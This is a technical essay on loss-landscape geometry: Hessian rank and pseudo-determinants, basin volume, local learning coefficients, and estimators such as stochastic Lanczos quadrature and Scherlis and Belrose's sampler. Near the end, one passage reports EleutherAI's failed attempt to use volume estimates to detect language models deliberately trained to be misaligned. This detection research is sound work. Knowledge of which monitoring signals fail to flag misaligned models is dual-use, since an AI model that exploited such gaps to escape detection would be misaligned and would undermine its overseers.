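For a single-output network that fits all N examples perfectly under squared loss, H = JᵀJ/N, where row i of J is the output gradient ∇fᵢ. A direction v has zero curvature if Jv = 0, meaning a small step along v leaves every training output unchanged to first order. H therefore has the same rank as J, which is the number of linearly independent gradients.

*Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (Constantinescu and Popescu, 2024) describes the standard case, in which the N gradients are independent and H has rank N. The zero directions are then tangent to the surface of perfect solutions, so for each one there is a curve that starts in that direction and along which the loss does not rise.

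The matrices JᵀJ and JJᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so for independent gradients

pdet H = det(JJᵀ/N)

The right-hand side is the ordinary determinant of an N-by-N matrix whose entries are the dot products of the examples' gradients, divided by N. With a million parameters and a thousand examples, a thousand-by-thousand matrix replaces a million-by-million one. The matrix JJᵀ is also known as the neural tangent kernel matrix.

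The determinant of JJᵀ is the squared volume of the parallelepiped whose edges are the gradients, so it is small when the gradients point in similar directions. If two examples have gradients of length 1 that meet at an angle φ, then pdet H = sin²φ/4, which is 0.25 at a right angle but 0.0027 at 6 degrees. The cross-section of the low-loss region is proportional to 1/√pdet H, so it is 9.6 times larger at 6 degrees than at a right angle. This is because each example confines the parameters to a slab in which the network's output for that example is nearly correct, and the overlap of two slabs gets longer as they become closer to parallel.

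For a straight-line fit, f = θ₀ + θ₁x, the gradient on an input x is (1, x), so similar inputs give similar gradients. With two examples, pdet H is (x₂ − x₁)²/4, the variance of the inputs. Moving the inputs from 0 and 1 to 0 and 0.1 makes the cross-section ten times larger, because a change in slope can now almost cancel a change in height.

We can also see this in the columns of J. Entry (j, k) of H is the average over the examples of ∂f/∂θⱼ times ∂f/∂θₖ. For the line, these derivatives are the functions 1 and x, which are nearly proportional on the training data if x hardly varies. If we call each of these functions a "feature" of the network, the cross-section is large when the network has few orthogonal features or weak ones. A feature in this technical sense need not correspond to anything recognisable, such as an edge detector in an image network.

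The forum post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* proposes a reason that gradients become linearly dependent in deep networks. Suppose k inputs produce identical activations at some layer. The rest of the network computes the same thing for each of them, so their gradients agree for all later parameters and can differ only for earlier ones. Subtracting the first gradient from each of the others therefore gives k − 1 differences that lie in the space of the earlier parameters. If k − 1 exceeds the number of those parameters, the gradients must be linearly dependent, which lowers the rank of J. ReLU strengthens the effect because a unit that is off for some input passes no gradient back to earlier layers.

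The link between H and JᵀJ depends on the loss, because the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs appears between Jᵀ and J. For squared loss, this matrix is a multiple of the identity, so H and J have the same rank at a perfect fit. For cross-entropy, it is diag(p) − ppᵀ, which always has a zero eigenvalue of its own.

Another reader suggested that "redundant data" might be a better name than "information loss", which seems right. For f = abx with inputs 1 and 2, the gradients (b, a) and (2b, 2a) are parallel for any a and b, even though the hidden activation ax differs between the two inputs. So a low rank doesn't show that the network has lost information, although information loss can lower the rank.

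The post also reports that, in experiments on ultra-small datasets, training found solutions with a rank-deficient J less often as the number of parameters grew. Exact linear dependence may therefore matter less in practice than near-dependence, which reduces the determinant without changing the rank.

*Depth, Not Data* (2026) gives exact eigenvalue counts for an idealised deep linear network that transmits only r independent directions from its d₀ inputs to its d_L outputs. Besides the zeros due to surplus weights, its Gauss-Newton matrix has r² dominant eigenvalues, r(d₀ + d_L − 2r) smaller nonzero ones and (d₀ − r)(d_L − r) further zeros. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are no further zeros if the network transmits all ten directions. If it transmits only two, there are 64, along with 4 dominant eigenvalues and 32 smaller ones. Discarding information therefore flattens the loss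 in this model. If all the transmitted directions have the same strength, each dominant eigenvalue is L times as large as each smaller nonzero one, where L is the number of layers, so outliers can arise from depth alone.

The amount of data also affects how clearly the zeros stand out. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the ratio α of data to parameters determines the whole spectrum in the limit of large dimension. At α = 0.5, half the eigenvalues are zero and a clear gap separates them from the rest, which lie between 0.17 and 5.8 after rescaling. At α = 2 and α = 1, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, but at α = 1 the density of eigenvalues diverges at zero. The pseudo-determinant is therefore hardest to compute reliably when there are about as many data points as parameters.

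Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, argues that the Hessian's rank is at most four times the number of classes times the number of units, including inputs, regardless of the number of examples. For VGG-16, an image network with 16 million parameters, this limit is 577,600, so at least 96% of the eigenvalues would be zero. Counting examples gives a tighter limit for the Gauss-Newton part, since 50,000 training images with nine free outputs each allow at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues. The derivation of Granziol's limit also ignores how ReLU units switch on and off from one input to the next, so it is more convincing for linear networks.

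### Small positive eigenvalues

Because the pseudo-determinant jumps when an eigenvalue reaches zero, a nearly zero eigenvalue is a bigger problem for it than an exact zero. If the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and δ, the pseudo-determinant is δ when δ > 0, but 1 when δ = 0. The same jump occurs in the earlier example with two gradients. As the angle between them shrinks, pdet H falls towards 0. When they coincide, the rank drops to 1 and pdet H jumps to 1, which is higher than its value for perpendicular gradients, even though the low-loss region is then at its largest.

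The volume changes continuously as δ approaches zero. Suppose the parameters can move at most 10 units either way in the third direction, and the error tolerance ε is 0.005. The ellipsoid's radius in that direction is √(2ε/δ) = 0.1/√δ, which reaches 10 at δ = 10⁻⁴. If δ falls further, the region can hardly grow, so an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ has nearly the same effect as zero. In general, a direction is effectively flat if its eigenvalue is well below 2ε/R², where R is the distance the parameters can move. Any cut-off therefore implies a choice of ε and R, even if it was chosen only to deal with rounding error.

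The choice of cut-off can strongly affect the pseudo-determinant when the spectrum has no gap. Suppose the j-th largest eigenvalue is 1/j. The log pseudo-determinant is −5,912 using the first 1,000 eigenvalues and −82,109 using the first 10,000. Two research groups using different cut-offs could disagree about which of two networks is flatter.

The number of training examples doesn't explain all of the near-zero eigenvalues. Arjevani (2026) points out in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that the bulk near zero remains when examples far outnumber parameters, and when the loss is averaged over the whole data distribution instead of a training set. In both cases, the lower bound of n − N doesn't guarantee any zeros.

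*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) attributes most of the bulk to symmetries that a network almost has. It starts from a two-layer linear network, where inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers leaves the output unchanged. With 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and 3 outputs, the network has 460 weights, so its Hessian has 460 eigenvalues. The symmetry makes 400 of them zero, and the other 60 correspond to the 60 entries of the overall input-output matrix.

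Kühn and Rosenow then introduce the nonlinearity gradually, using a strength s that runs from 0, where the hidden units are linear, to 1, where they are ReLUs. Of the 400 zero eigenvalues, 20 stay at zero because ReLU networks still have an exact rescaling symmetry for each hidden unit. Nearly all of the others grow in proportion to s² because the output is a weighted sum of a linear part and an absolute-value part with weight s/2. The linear part has no gradient along the symmetry directions, so the output's gradient there is proportional to s, and the Gauss-Newton matrix is quadratic in that gradient.

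In the ellipsoid formula, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 would divide about 377 small eigenvalues by 100 each and so multiply the volume by about 10³⁷⁷. The quadratic approximation would surely fail before the region became that large. At s = 0 these eigenvalues are zero, so the pseudo-determinant excludes them.

To test the idea on real data, Kühn and Rosenow trained a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights on CIFAR-10. They equalised the variance of the 100 main input directions and kept the remaining variance small. The corresponding linear network then has 900 directions of high curvature, and nearly all its other directions belong to what they call the symmetry subspace. All but nine of the ReLU network's leading 900 eigenvectors lay almost entirely outside that subspace. Its top 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900 high-curvature directions, and the remaining 400,000 or so covered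 only 5%.

The low-curvature eigenvectors would lie almost entirely inside the symmetry subspace even if they were random, since it has 99.8% of the dimensions. The strong evidence is that the high-curvature eigenvectors avoid it. The network was also simple, with 53% test accuracy, and the transition was less sharp without the adjustment to the input variances. Kühn and Rosenow found a similar pattern in a small convolutional network, but only predict that it extends to the fully connected parts of transformers.

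Arjevani finds that exact weight symmetries generally explain only a vanishing share of the zero directions in the networks he studied. This is compatible with Kühn and Rosenow's result, because exact rescaling symmetries give one zero per hidden unit, or 256 out of 410,880 in the CIFAR-10 network. Arjevani's explanation also relies on broken symmetry. He compares each network with a nearby, more symmetric set-up, such as the same network without its final bias. The Hessian of the more symmetric set-up has large groups of equal eigenvalues, which split into the observed clusters when he returns to the original set-up. For a problem with k classes, he constructs solutions at which only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero.

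Some measured zeros may be artefacts of the software. Arjevani gives the example of averaging ReLU(x − w) over normally distributed x. The average is a smooth function of w with second derivative 0.40 at w = 0. For each individual x, however, the function is two straight pieces joined at a kink. The average's curvature comes entirely from these kinks, but automatic differentiation returns a second derivative of zero for each x, so averaging more samples doesn't help. For ReLU networks, a Hessian computed in the usual way can therefore miss some of the curvature that the loss has over distances large enough to cross many kinks.

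### Low curvature from confident predictions

Confident predictions also make the eigenvalues small under cross-entropy. With two classes, if p is the probability assigned to the correct class, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin log(p/(1 − p)) is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

| Margin | p | Curvature p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
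| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Suppose every example has a margin of 5. Doubling the weights of the last layer raises each margin to 10 without changing any classification, but p(1 − p) falls by a factor of 146. The gradients of the output with respect to the earlier layers' weights also double, which offsets this fall by a factor of at most 4, so every nonzero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix falls by a factor of at least 37. If there are 100 nonzero eigenvalues, the estimated cross-section grows by a factor of at least 10⁷⁸.

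The quadratic approximation exaggerates the room this creates. At a margin of 10 and ε = 0.005, it allows the margin to change by 14.8 in either direction, but a fall of 14.8 would leave the example misclassified with a loss of 4.8. The true loss reaches the threshold after a fall of only 4.7, and it never reaches the threshold if the margin rises. Because the loss keeps decreasing as the margin rises, it may have no minimum at any finite weights. Wei and Schwab avoided this problem with label smoothing, which sets the target probability slightly below 1.

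Granziol measured the effect in logistic regression on MNIST. Stronger weight decay kept the weights smaller and raised validation accuracy from 93.48% to 94.08%, but it also raised the largest eigenvalue from 12.26 to 15.84 and the mean eigenvalue from 0.0132 to 0.0171. The penalty's own curvature, with a coefficient of 0.0005, is far too small to explain these increases. The better classifier was therefore sharper by both measures. Comparing cross-entropy Hessians is informative only if the networks have similar margins or the comparison accounts for the difference.

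### Directions that are flat only to second order

Two minima can have identical Hessians but low-loss regions that shrink at different rates. Kühn and Rosenow use the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which is zero on a circle of radius 1. At the point (1, 0) the eigenvalues are 8 and 0. As with the curve ab = 1, a straight step along the zero direction raises the loss only by the fourth power of the step's length. The region L ≤ ε is a ring with area 2π√ε.

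The Hessian of 4x² + y⁴ at its minimum also has eigenvalues 8 and 0, but this function has no curve of minima, and the area of the region is about 1.75ε^(3/4). No function of the Hessian at a single point can distinguish the two cases, even though at ε = 10⁻⁴ the ring has an area of 0.063 and this region has an area of 0.0017.

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers both examples. If the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near the minimum, the volume of the low-loss region for small ε is

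Volume ≈ C ε^LLC (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

where LLC is the local learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Where the loss is Morse–Bott, the LLC is r/2 and m is 1, in agreement with the earlier volume formula. The pseudo-determinant then affects only the constant C. A comparison of LLCs therefore ignores the differences in cross-section that the pseudo-determinant measures, and at a realistic ε these can be the larger effect.

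L = x⁴ is the simplest loss whose LLC differs from r/2. Its Hessian at the minimum is zero, so r/2 = 0, but the low-loss region has length 2ε^(1/4), which gives an LLC of ¼. At ε = 10⁻⁸ the region has length 0.02, which is 100 times the length for x², whereas a truly flat direction would make it infinitely long.

The rank r still restricts the LLC. Each direction with a positive eigenvalue contributes ½. In the other directions, the leading term can't be cubic, because a cubic term would take the loss below its minimum on one side. The loss therefore rises no faster than the fourth power of the distance, and each of these directions contributes at most ¼ on average. The LLC lies between r/2 and r/2 + (n − r)/4. For a million parameters and a rank of 50,000, the Hessian alone only places the LLC between 25,000 and 262,500.

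The low-loss region behaves differently again where surfaces of minima cross. Take L = a²b² on the square where a and b both lie between −1 and 1. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the loss of the earlier two-parameter network ab when its target is 0 instead of 1. The minima are the two axes, and L ≤ ε means that |ab| ≤ √ε. In the positive quarter of the square, b can take any value up to 1 if a is below √ε, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger a the height is √ε/a, and integrating it from √ε to 1 gives √ε × ½ log(1/ε). Adding the four quarters gives

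Area = 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε)

So the LLC is ½ and the multiplicity is 2.

The pseudo-determinant formula fails at the crossing. At a point (a, 0) on one axis, the only nonzero eigenvalue is 2a², so pdet(H)^(−½) is 1/(√2|a|), and its integral along the axis diverges at a = 0. The true area is finite because the region's width stops growing as 1/|a| near the crossing. The logarithm comes from cutting off the integral at |a| = √ε. At the crossing, the Hessian is zero and the pseudo-determinant is 1 by convention, while at (0.01, 0) it is 0.0002. The pseudo-determinant therefore makes the crossing appear far sharper than the points next to it, even though the region is widest at the crossing.

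The low-loss volume is also concentrated near the crossing. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the inner square from −0.1 to 0.1 contains a tenth of the length of the axes but 55% of the low-loss area. Something similar can happen in a network that can fit the data without one of its hidden units. Setting either the incoming or the outgoing weights to zero removes the unit's contribution, and the two sets of solutions meet where both are zero.

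### Estimating the LLC by sampling

We can't calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large network by hand, but we can estimate it from how much the loss rises when the weights are randomly perturbed. Suppose we sample points near the minimum with probability proportional to exp(−z(L − L*)), where L* is the loss at the minimum and a larger z favors points with lower loss. If the volume of the region with loss within ε of L* scales as ε^LLC, the average of L − L* is LLC/z, so multiplying that average by z gives the LLC. A quadratic direction contributes ½ to the LLC and a quartic one ¼, whatever their coefficients.

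The sampler starts at the trained parameters and takes gradient steps with added noise, while a weak spring-like force keeps it from drifting far along flat directions. A common choice is z = N/log N, which is about 4,600 for 50,000 examples. Researchers mostly use the estimate to follow a network through training, where a change in the LLC can indicate a change in how tightly the data constrain the parameters.

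The spring brings back the problem of the cut-off. If its strength is γ, a direction with eigenvalue λ contributes not ½ but

½ × zλ/(zλ + γ)

With z = 4,600 and γ = 100, an eigenvalue of 1 contributes 0.49 to the estimate and one of 0.001 contributes 0.02. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is therefore half of a smoothed count of the eigenvalues above γ/z, much like the soft rank that Shoham and colleagues propose. The estimate has the advantage of including higher-order terms, but it still depends on z and γ.

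Where sets of minima cross, the logarithmic factor in the volume causes another error. For L = a²b², the slope of log area against log ε is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and only 0.45 at ε = 10⁻⁸, although the LLC is 0.5. If training has not reached a minimum, the sampler can find points with lower loss than the starting point, which may make the estimate negative.

The wide spread of eigenvalues makes sampling difficult. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, or the sampler overshoots and overestimates the loss. But with steps that small, the sampler needs on the order of a million steps to cover the typical spread along a direction with a millionth of that curvature, so a short run underestimates that direction's contribution. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared samplers on deep linear networks, where theory gives the exact LLC. The best sampler adapts the step size for each parameter,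 as the standard training algorithm RMSProp does.

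## Estimating determinants and volumes in large networks

The LLC describes how fast a low-loss region shrinks, but not how large it is. To estimate its size, we need either the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues or a direct measurement of the region. Computing all the eigenvalues is practical only for very small networks, because for n parameters the Hessian has n² entries and the computation takes on the order of n³ operations. With a million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹² entries, which take up 4 terabytes at 32-bit precision, and the computation takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations. With 120 billion parameters, the Hessian has 1.4 × 10²² entries.

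### Multiplying the Hessian by a vector

Multiplying the Hessian by a single vector v is much cheaper. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + hv) − ∇L(θ − hv)) / 2h

Here h is a small step. The calculation needs two ordinary gradient passes and stores only vectors of length n. Granziol and Juarev adapted it to models whose parameters are spread over many processors. One product for a 32-billion-parameter language model took them 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

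The precision is limited because the curvature changes along the way if h is too large, and rounding errors dominate if h is too small. With the best choice of h, Granziol and Juarev put the typical error at about 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Eigenvalues much smaller than the error are indistinguishable from zero.

A common shortcut is to keep one block of the Hessian for each layer and ignore all interactions between layers. The determinant is then the product of the blocks' determinants. If the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, this product is never smaller than the true determinant, so the shortcut never overestimates the volume. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 elsewhere has determinant of about 0.02, but dropping the off-diagonal entries gives 1. Granziol and Juarev tested the shortcut on Qwen-0.6B, a small language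 model. They multiplied random vectors by the full Hessian and by its 28 diagonal blocks, and found an average relative error of 94%.

### The largest eigenvalues only

Repeated multiplication by H finds the largest eigenvalues first, which suggests multiplying those and ignoring the rest. Wu and colleagues use the logarithm of this product,

V(k) = log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λₖ

with the eigenvalues in decreasing order. A large V(k) indicates a small region. They calculated it for a digit classifier with 3,781 parameters trained on 512 images, which is small enough for the full Hessian.

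The choice of k can change which minimum looks flatter. Suppose two minima each have 100 nonzero eigenvalues. At the first, ten equal 10 and ninety equal 0.1. At the second, ten equal 5 and ninety equal 0.5. V(10) is 23.0 at the first minimum and 16.1 at the second, which makes the second region look about 32 times larger. But V(100) is −184.2 at the first and −46.3 at the second, so the first region is actually about 10³⁰ times larger. Stopping at k = 10 amounts to assuming that the other ninety eigenvalues are the same at both minima.

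The number of training examples doesn't suggest a natural k for this classifier either. Its 512 images, with nine free outputs each, allow up to 4,608 nonzero eigenvalues, more than the classifier has parameters. V(k) does have one advantage over the pseudo-determinant, which is that rescaling the loss can't change how it ranks networks, because k is the same for all of them.

For an image network with about half a million parameters, even V(k) required too much computation, so Wu and colleagues used the Frobenius norm of the Hessian instead. They estimated its square, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, by averaging the squared length of Hv over 100 random Gaussian vectors v. The average of vᵀHv estimates the trace in the same way.

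The Frobenius norm is even less sensitive to small eigenvalues than the trace. If the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, reducing the last one to 0.0001 makes the region ten times larger, but the trace falls by only 0.01% and the squared Frobenius norm by one part in a hundred million.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature takes all the eigenvalues into account without computing them individually. It estimates the logarithm of the damped determinant, log det(H + cI), which is the sum of log(λᵢ + c) over all n eigenvalues. Write A for H + cI. The method has five steps:

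1. Draw a vector whose n entries are +1 or −1 at random, and divide it by √n to get a vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply q₁ by A, subtract the part of the result that lies along q₁, and rescale the remainder to length 1. This is q₂. Multiply q₂ by A, subtract the parts along q₁ and q₂, and continue in the same way until there are m vectors.
3. Form the m-by-m matrix with entries qᵢᵀAqⱼ. Find its eigenvalues ν₁, …, νₘ and, for each one, the squared first entry wⱼ of its eigenvector. These weights add up to 1.
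4. Calculate n(w₁ log ν₁ + … + wₘ log νₘ).
5. Repeat with new random vectors and average the results.

To see why this works, let aᵢ be the component of q₁ along the i-th eigenvector of A. Because aᵢ² averages 1/n, n times the sum of aᵢ² log(λᵢ + c) equals log det A on average. Steps 2 to 4 replace the n unknown terms in this sum with m known ones. *A Range-Deflated Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature Method for Large-Scale Log-Determinant Estimation* (Mbingui, Tambue and Karambal, 2026) explains that this replacement is a Gaussian quadrature rule, a standard way to approximate an integral by a weighted sum at a few well-chosen points. The rule would be exact if the logarithm were a polynomial of degree 2m − 1 or less.

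With m = 1, the only point is q₁ᵀAq₁, which is about tr(A)/n, so the method gives no more information than the trace. In the earlier example with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01, if q₁ gives them equal weight, one step gives a log determinant of 0, while two give the correct value of −3.92. Using too few steps always makes the estimated determinant too large and the volume too small, because the even derivatives of the logarithm are all negative.

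The number of steps needed depends on the ratio of A's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Zhang and Spall (2026), in *Estimating Hessian Log-Determinants without Forming the Hessian Matrix*, give an upper bound on the quadrature error. Each extra step cuts this bound by roughly 73% if the ratio is 10, but by only about 0.4% if it is a million. The ratio stays below 14 in their test problems, but for a network whose largest eigenvalue is 100, damping with c = 10⁻⁴ gives a ratio of a million.

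Hebbar's post *Hessian and Basin volume* recommends this method for the damped determinant, but warns that it works well only if the damping is significantly larger than the method's resolution. For example, suppose that 950,000 eigenvalues are exactly zero, but the quadrature places them at 10⁻⁴. The error depends on c as follows:

| Damping c | Error in log det(H + cI) | Resulting underestimate of the volume |
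|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 9,450 | 2,050 orders of magnitude |
| 10⁻⁴ | 658,000 | 143,000 orders of magnitude |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4,380,000 | 952,000 orders of magnitude |

If the quadrature places them at −10⁻⁴ instead, the two smaller values of c require taking the logarithm of zero or of a negative number. Zhang and Spall's algorithm stops without an answer in such cases. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which uses the same quadrature to estimate the trace of the Hessian's square root, shifts the whole spectrum up by the size of the most negative eigenvalue. For a log determinant, this shift would mean setting c to the size of that eigenvalue, which is unrelated to the prior.

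The random vectors add an error of their own. Reducing it by a factor of 10 normally takes 100 times as many vectors. Mbingui and colleagues reduce the randomness by first finding a small subspace that captures the dominant part of the matrix. They treat that subspace without random sampling and use random vectors only for the rest. They tested this on large sparse matrices, not on networks, but it ought to suit damped Hessians, because

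log det(H + cI) = n log c + log det(I + H/c)

and zero eigenvalues contribute nothing to the last term.

A small percentage error in the log determinant can mean a huge error in the volume. Zhang and Spall's largest test is a statistical model with 3,002 parameters and a known answer. Their method, which estimates even the Hessian-vector products from noisy function values, had a typical error of 41.3 in the log determinant, or 0.93%. Because volume scales with the inverse square root of the determinant, that error changes the volume by a factor of e^(41.3/2), or about 900 million.

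For comparing minima, the error in the difference between two log determinants matters more than the error in each. In another test, Zhang and Spall used log determinants to choose the best of six sensor layouts. Their method had a typical error of 2.48 and found the best layout 54% of the time. A finite-difference method had an error of 5.50 but found the best layout 78% of the time, because much of its error was common to all six layouts and cancelled out in the comparison.

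### The largest models so far

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and noted that no public work had reported a full spectrum for a model with more than 7 billion parameters. In 2026, Granziol and Juarev applied the ten-step estimate described earlier to a 120-billion-parameter model. Both studies estimated the eigenvalue density, not a log determinant.

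Getting a log determinant from the 120-billion-parameter estimate would be difficult. The estimate has very few points, and a c large enough to make the spectrum's large negative eigenvalues positive would far outweigh most of the other eigenvalues.

Memory is another obstacle. Rounding errors make the method find the same eigenvalue repeatedly unless step 2 subtracts the parts along all the earlier vectors, as *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) does. This requires storing those vectors, and ten of them contain 1.2 trillion numbers for this model, so Granziol and Juarev skipped the full subtraction. They ran only ten steps and saw no obvious distortion, but a longer run would be more vulnerable to it.

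### Measuring the region in random directions

A different approach is to measure the low-loss region itself. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, draw a random direction u from the minimum and find the distance r(u) at which the loss crosses a threshold. They do this for 3,000 directions, average r(u)ⁿ, and multiply by Vₙ, the volume of the unit ball:

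Volume = Vₙ × average of r(u)ⁿ

This follows from dividing the region into thin cones with their tips at the minimum, since each cone's volume is proportional to r(u)ⁿ. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over all possible sets of random directions is the true volume, and it doesn't require the loss to be quadratic.

The cones cover only points that a straight line can connect to the minimum without leaving the region. When the valley follows the curve ab = 1 and ε = 0.005, a straight line from (1, 1) along the flat direction leaves the region after a distance of 0.45, although the valley is infinitely long. The method therefore measures only the part of a curved valley near the chosen minimum.

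Although the estimate is unbiased, in a large network it is almost always far too small. Scherlis and Belrose explain this using an ellipsoid with radii R₁, …, Rₙ. In the direction u, the distance to its surface satisfies

1/r² = u₁²/R₁² + … + uₙ²/Rₙ²

In high dimensions, a random unit vector u has a small component along every axis, with each uᵢ² averaging 1/n. So 1/r² is close to the average of the 1/Rᵢ², and r² is close to the harmonic mean of the squared radii. The true volume depends on the product of the radii, and therefore on their geometric mean, whose square is larger than that harmonic mean unless all the radii are equal.

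For example, suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has 500 radii of 1 and 500 radii of 100. The geometric mean is 10, but a typical random direction gives r = 1.41. Volume scales with the 1,000th power of these values, so the typical estimate is too small by about 850 orders of magnitude. The average is still correct in principle because extremely rare directions, which lie almost entirely along the long axes, have enormous values of rⁿ. But 3,000 samples would almost certainly include none of them. Most samples would also lie within about 20 orders of magnitude of the typical value, so the error could not be detected from the samples.

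Since Rᵢ² = 2ε/λᵢ, the harmonic mean of the squared radii is 2εn/tr H, and the typical estimate is Vₙ(2εn/tr H)^(n/2). This equals the lower bound that the trace gives on the volume. Hebbar's post likewise describes what the method tracks in practice as "quite trace-like". The post also notes that the true volume is usually infinite, so the median estimate keeps rising as the number of samples grows. Damping fixes this, but the estimate still tracks something like the trace. Huang and colleagues report that volumes differ by 10,000 orders of magnitude between minima, but they may mostly be measuring differences in something like the trace.

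### Scherlis and Belrose's estimator

Scherlis and Belrose made three changes to this method. First, they replaced the low-loss region with a region where the network behaves similarly to the trained one. For a given input, let p be the probabilities the trained network assigns to the possible outputs, and q the probabilities it assigns after a change to its parameters. The KL divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over the outputs, and is zero if p and q are equal. The region extends in each direction until the average divergence over a set of inputs reaches a threshold, usually 0.01. With two possible outputs, a divergence of 0.01 is about the difference between a 50% and a 57% probability.

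This definition requires only inputs, not correct answers. The divergence is always at its minimum at the trained parameters, even if training stopped before the loss reached a minimum, so its Hessian there has no negative eigenvalues. That Hessian is the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian of cross-entropy loss on the same inputs.

The second change replaces ordinary volume with the Gaussian prior described earlier. The factor rⁿ becomes an integral of the Gaussian density along the direction u, from the trained parameters out to the distance r. The integral stays finite even if r is infinite. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, explains in a follow-up post that the Gaussian is centred at zero because initialisation centres the weights there.

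The third change, importance sampling, addresses the underestimate. Scherlis and Belrose multiply a random direction u by a matrix P, the preconditioner, which stretches it towards directions in which they expect the region to be long. They measure r along Pu and divide rⁿ by |Pu|ⁿ to correct for the uneven sampling. P must have determinant 1 so that it changes the region's shape but not its volume.

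For an ellipse with radii 10 and 0.1, the best choice is P = diag(10, 0.1). It sends every unit vector u to a point on the edge of the ellipse, so r equals |Pu| and the ratio is 1 in every direction. One sample then gives the exact area, π. For any ellipsoid, the best P is proportional to H^(−½).

The true volume is unknown for real networks, so Scherlis and Belrose use Markov's inequality to compare preconditioners. A non-negative estimate whose average is the true volume has at most a 1 in 10ᵐ chance of exceeding it by m orders of magnitude. Overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is practically impossible, while underestimating by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude is normal. The preconditioner that gives the largest estimate is therefore almost certainly the most accurate.

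Scherlis and Belrose compared several preconditioners on a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, using 3,000 samples for each. The full Hessian of the KL divergence gave nearly the same result as no preconditioner. Its diagonal did much better, as did an easily computed approximation to the diagonal. The running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter during training also did much better. These averages require no extra computation, so Scherlis and Belrose used them for the larger networks.

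The full Hessian should have been the best choice if the region were the ellipsoid that the Hessian predicts, and its poor result surprised them. They suggest that the flattest directions at the trained parameters may not line up with the region's longest directions. They also tuned a constant that limits how far P stretches the flattest directions, and the best value was ten times larger for the full Hessian than for its diagonal. These results, from one small network, are evidence that the Hessian at a single point describes the region's shape poorly, and they count against estimating volume from any product of that Hessian's eigenvalues.

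### What the estimates show

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random initialisation of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, has a probability of about 10^(−3.6×10⁸) of landing in the region of similar behaviour. This is about 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits used to store a parameter at single precision. Either the estimated probability is still much too small, or the trained weights lie far from the centre of the prior.

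Scherlis and Belrose also varied the threshold and found that, on a log-log plot, the estimated probability rises with a slope of about n/2, as it would for a quadratic function with no flat directions. The LLC is usually well below n/2, and they attribute the difference to their use of KL divergence or of a Gaussian prior.

The estimator could also produce this slope. For L = x₁² + x₂² in three dimensions, r is proportional to √ε in almost every direction, so r³ is proportional to ε^(3/2). But the region where L is below ε is a cylinder, and the volume of a fixed length of it is proportional to ε. The Pythia test used only 10,926 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has about 50,000, so most of the input embeddings never affected the output. The loss is exactly flat in those parameters, so the true slope must be below n/2 at small thresholds.

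The estimated volume of Pythia falls during training, steeply at first and then more gradually. This fits the idea that a network needs a longer description as it learns more. The estimates with and without preconditioning fall in parallel.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained two versions of ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume at the end of training, with or without preconditioning. Its volume was larger for much of training, but fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit. The final difference also appeared on ordinary training images, where the two networks behave alike.

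The argument that larger estimates are more accurate applies only to estimates for the same network. Each estimate is a lower bound, so a network with a smaller estimate could still have the larger volume if the method underestimates it more. Scherlis and Belrose report the estimates without preconditioning because a preconditioner might favour one network over another. But for the normal ConvNeXt, a single extreme sample dominates that estimate, so it is not a very stable check.

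Later tests of the estimator were disappointing. EleutherAI expected deeper random networks and those with larger weights to have smaller volumes, but its follow-up post reported no such pattern. When it trained ReLU and GELU networks on modular addition, the two types had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks went on to generalise.

EleutherAI also tried using volume to detect language models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Random weight changes altered these models' behaviour slightly less than that of the aligned models, and the volume estimates separated the two groups poorly. In another test, EleutherAI treated inputs with small volumes as suspicious. This method scored 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance, while the best alternative scored 0.76. EleutherAI said it did not plan to pursue this line of research.

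## Why a larger low-loss region might mean better generalisation

Even an exact measurement of a region's volume is of little use unless volume is related to error on new data. The oldest argument that it is comes from data compression, and later ones come from Bayesian statistics and learning theory. Most of these arguments depend on the same quantity, the logarithm of the region's probability under a prior.

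### Description length

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. The sender can transmit either every label or a trained network followed by corrections for its mistakes. Under the minimum description length principle, the best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A wide low-loss region shortens the message because the sender can round the weights coarsely and still stay inside it.

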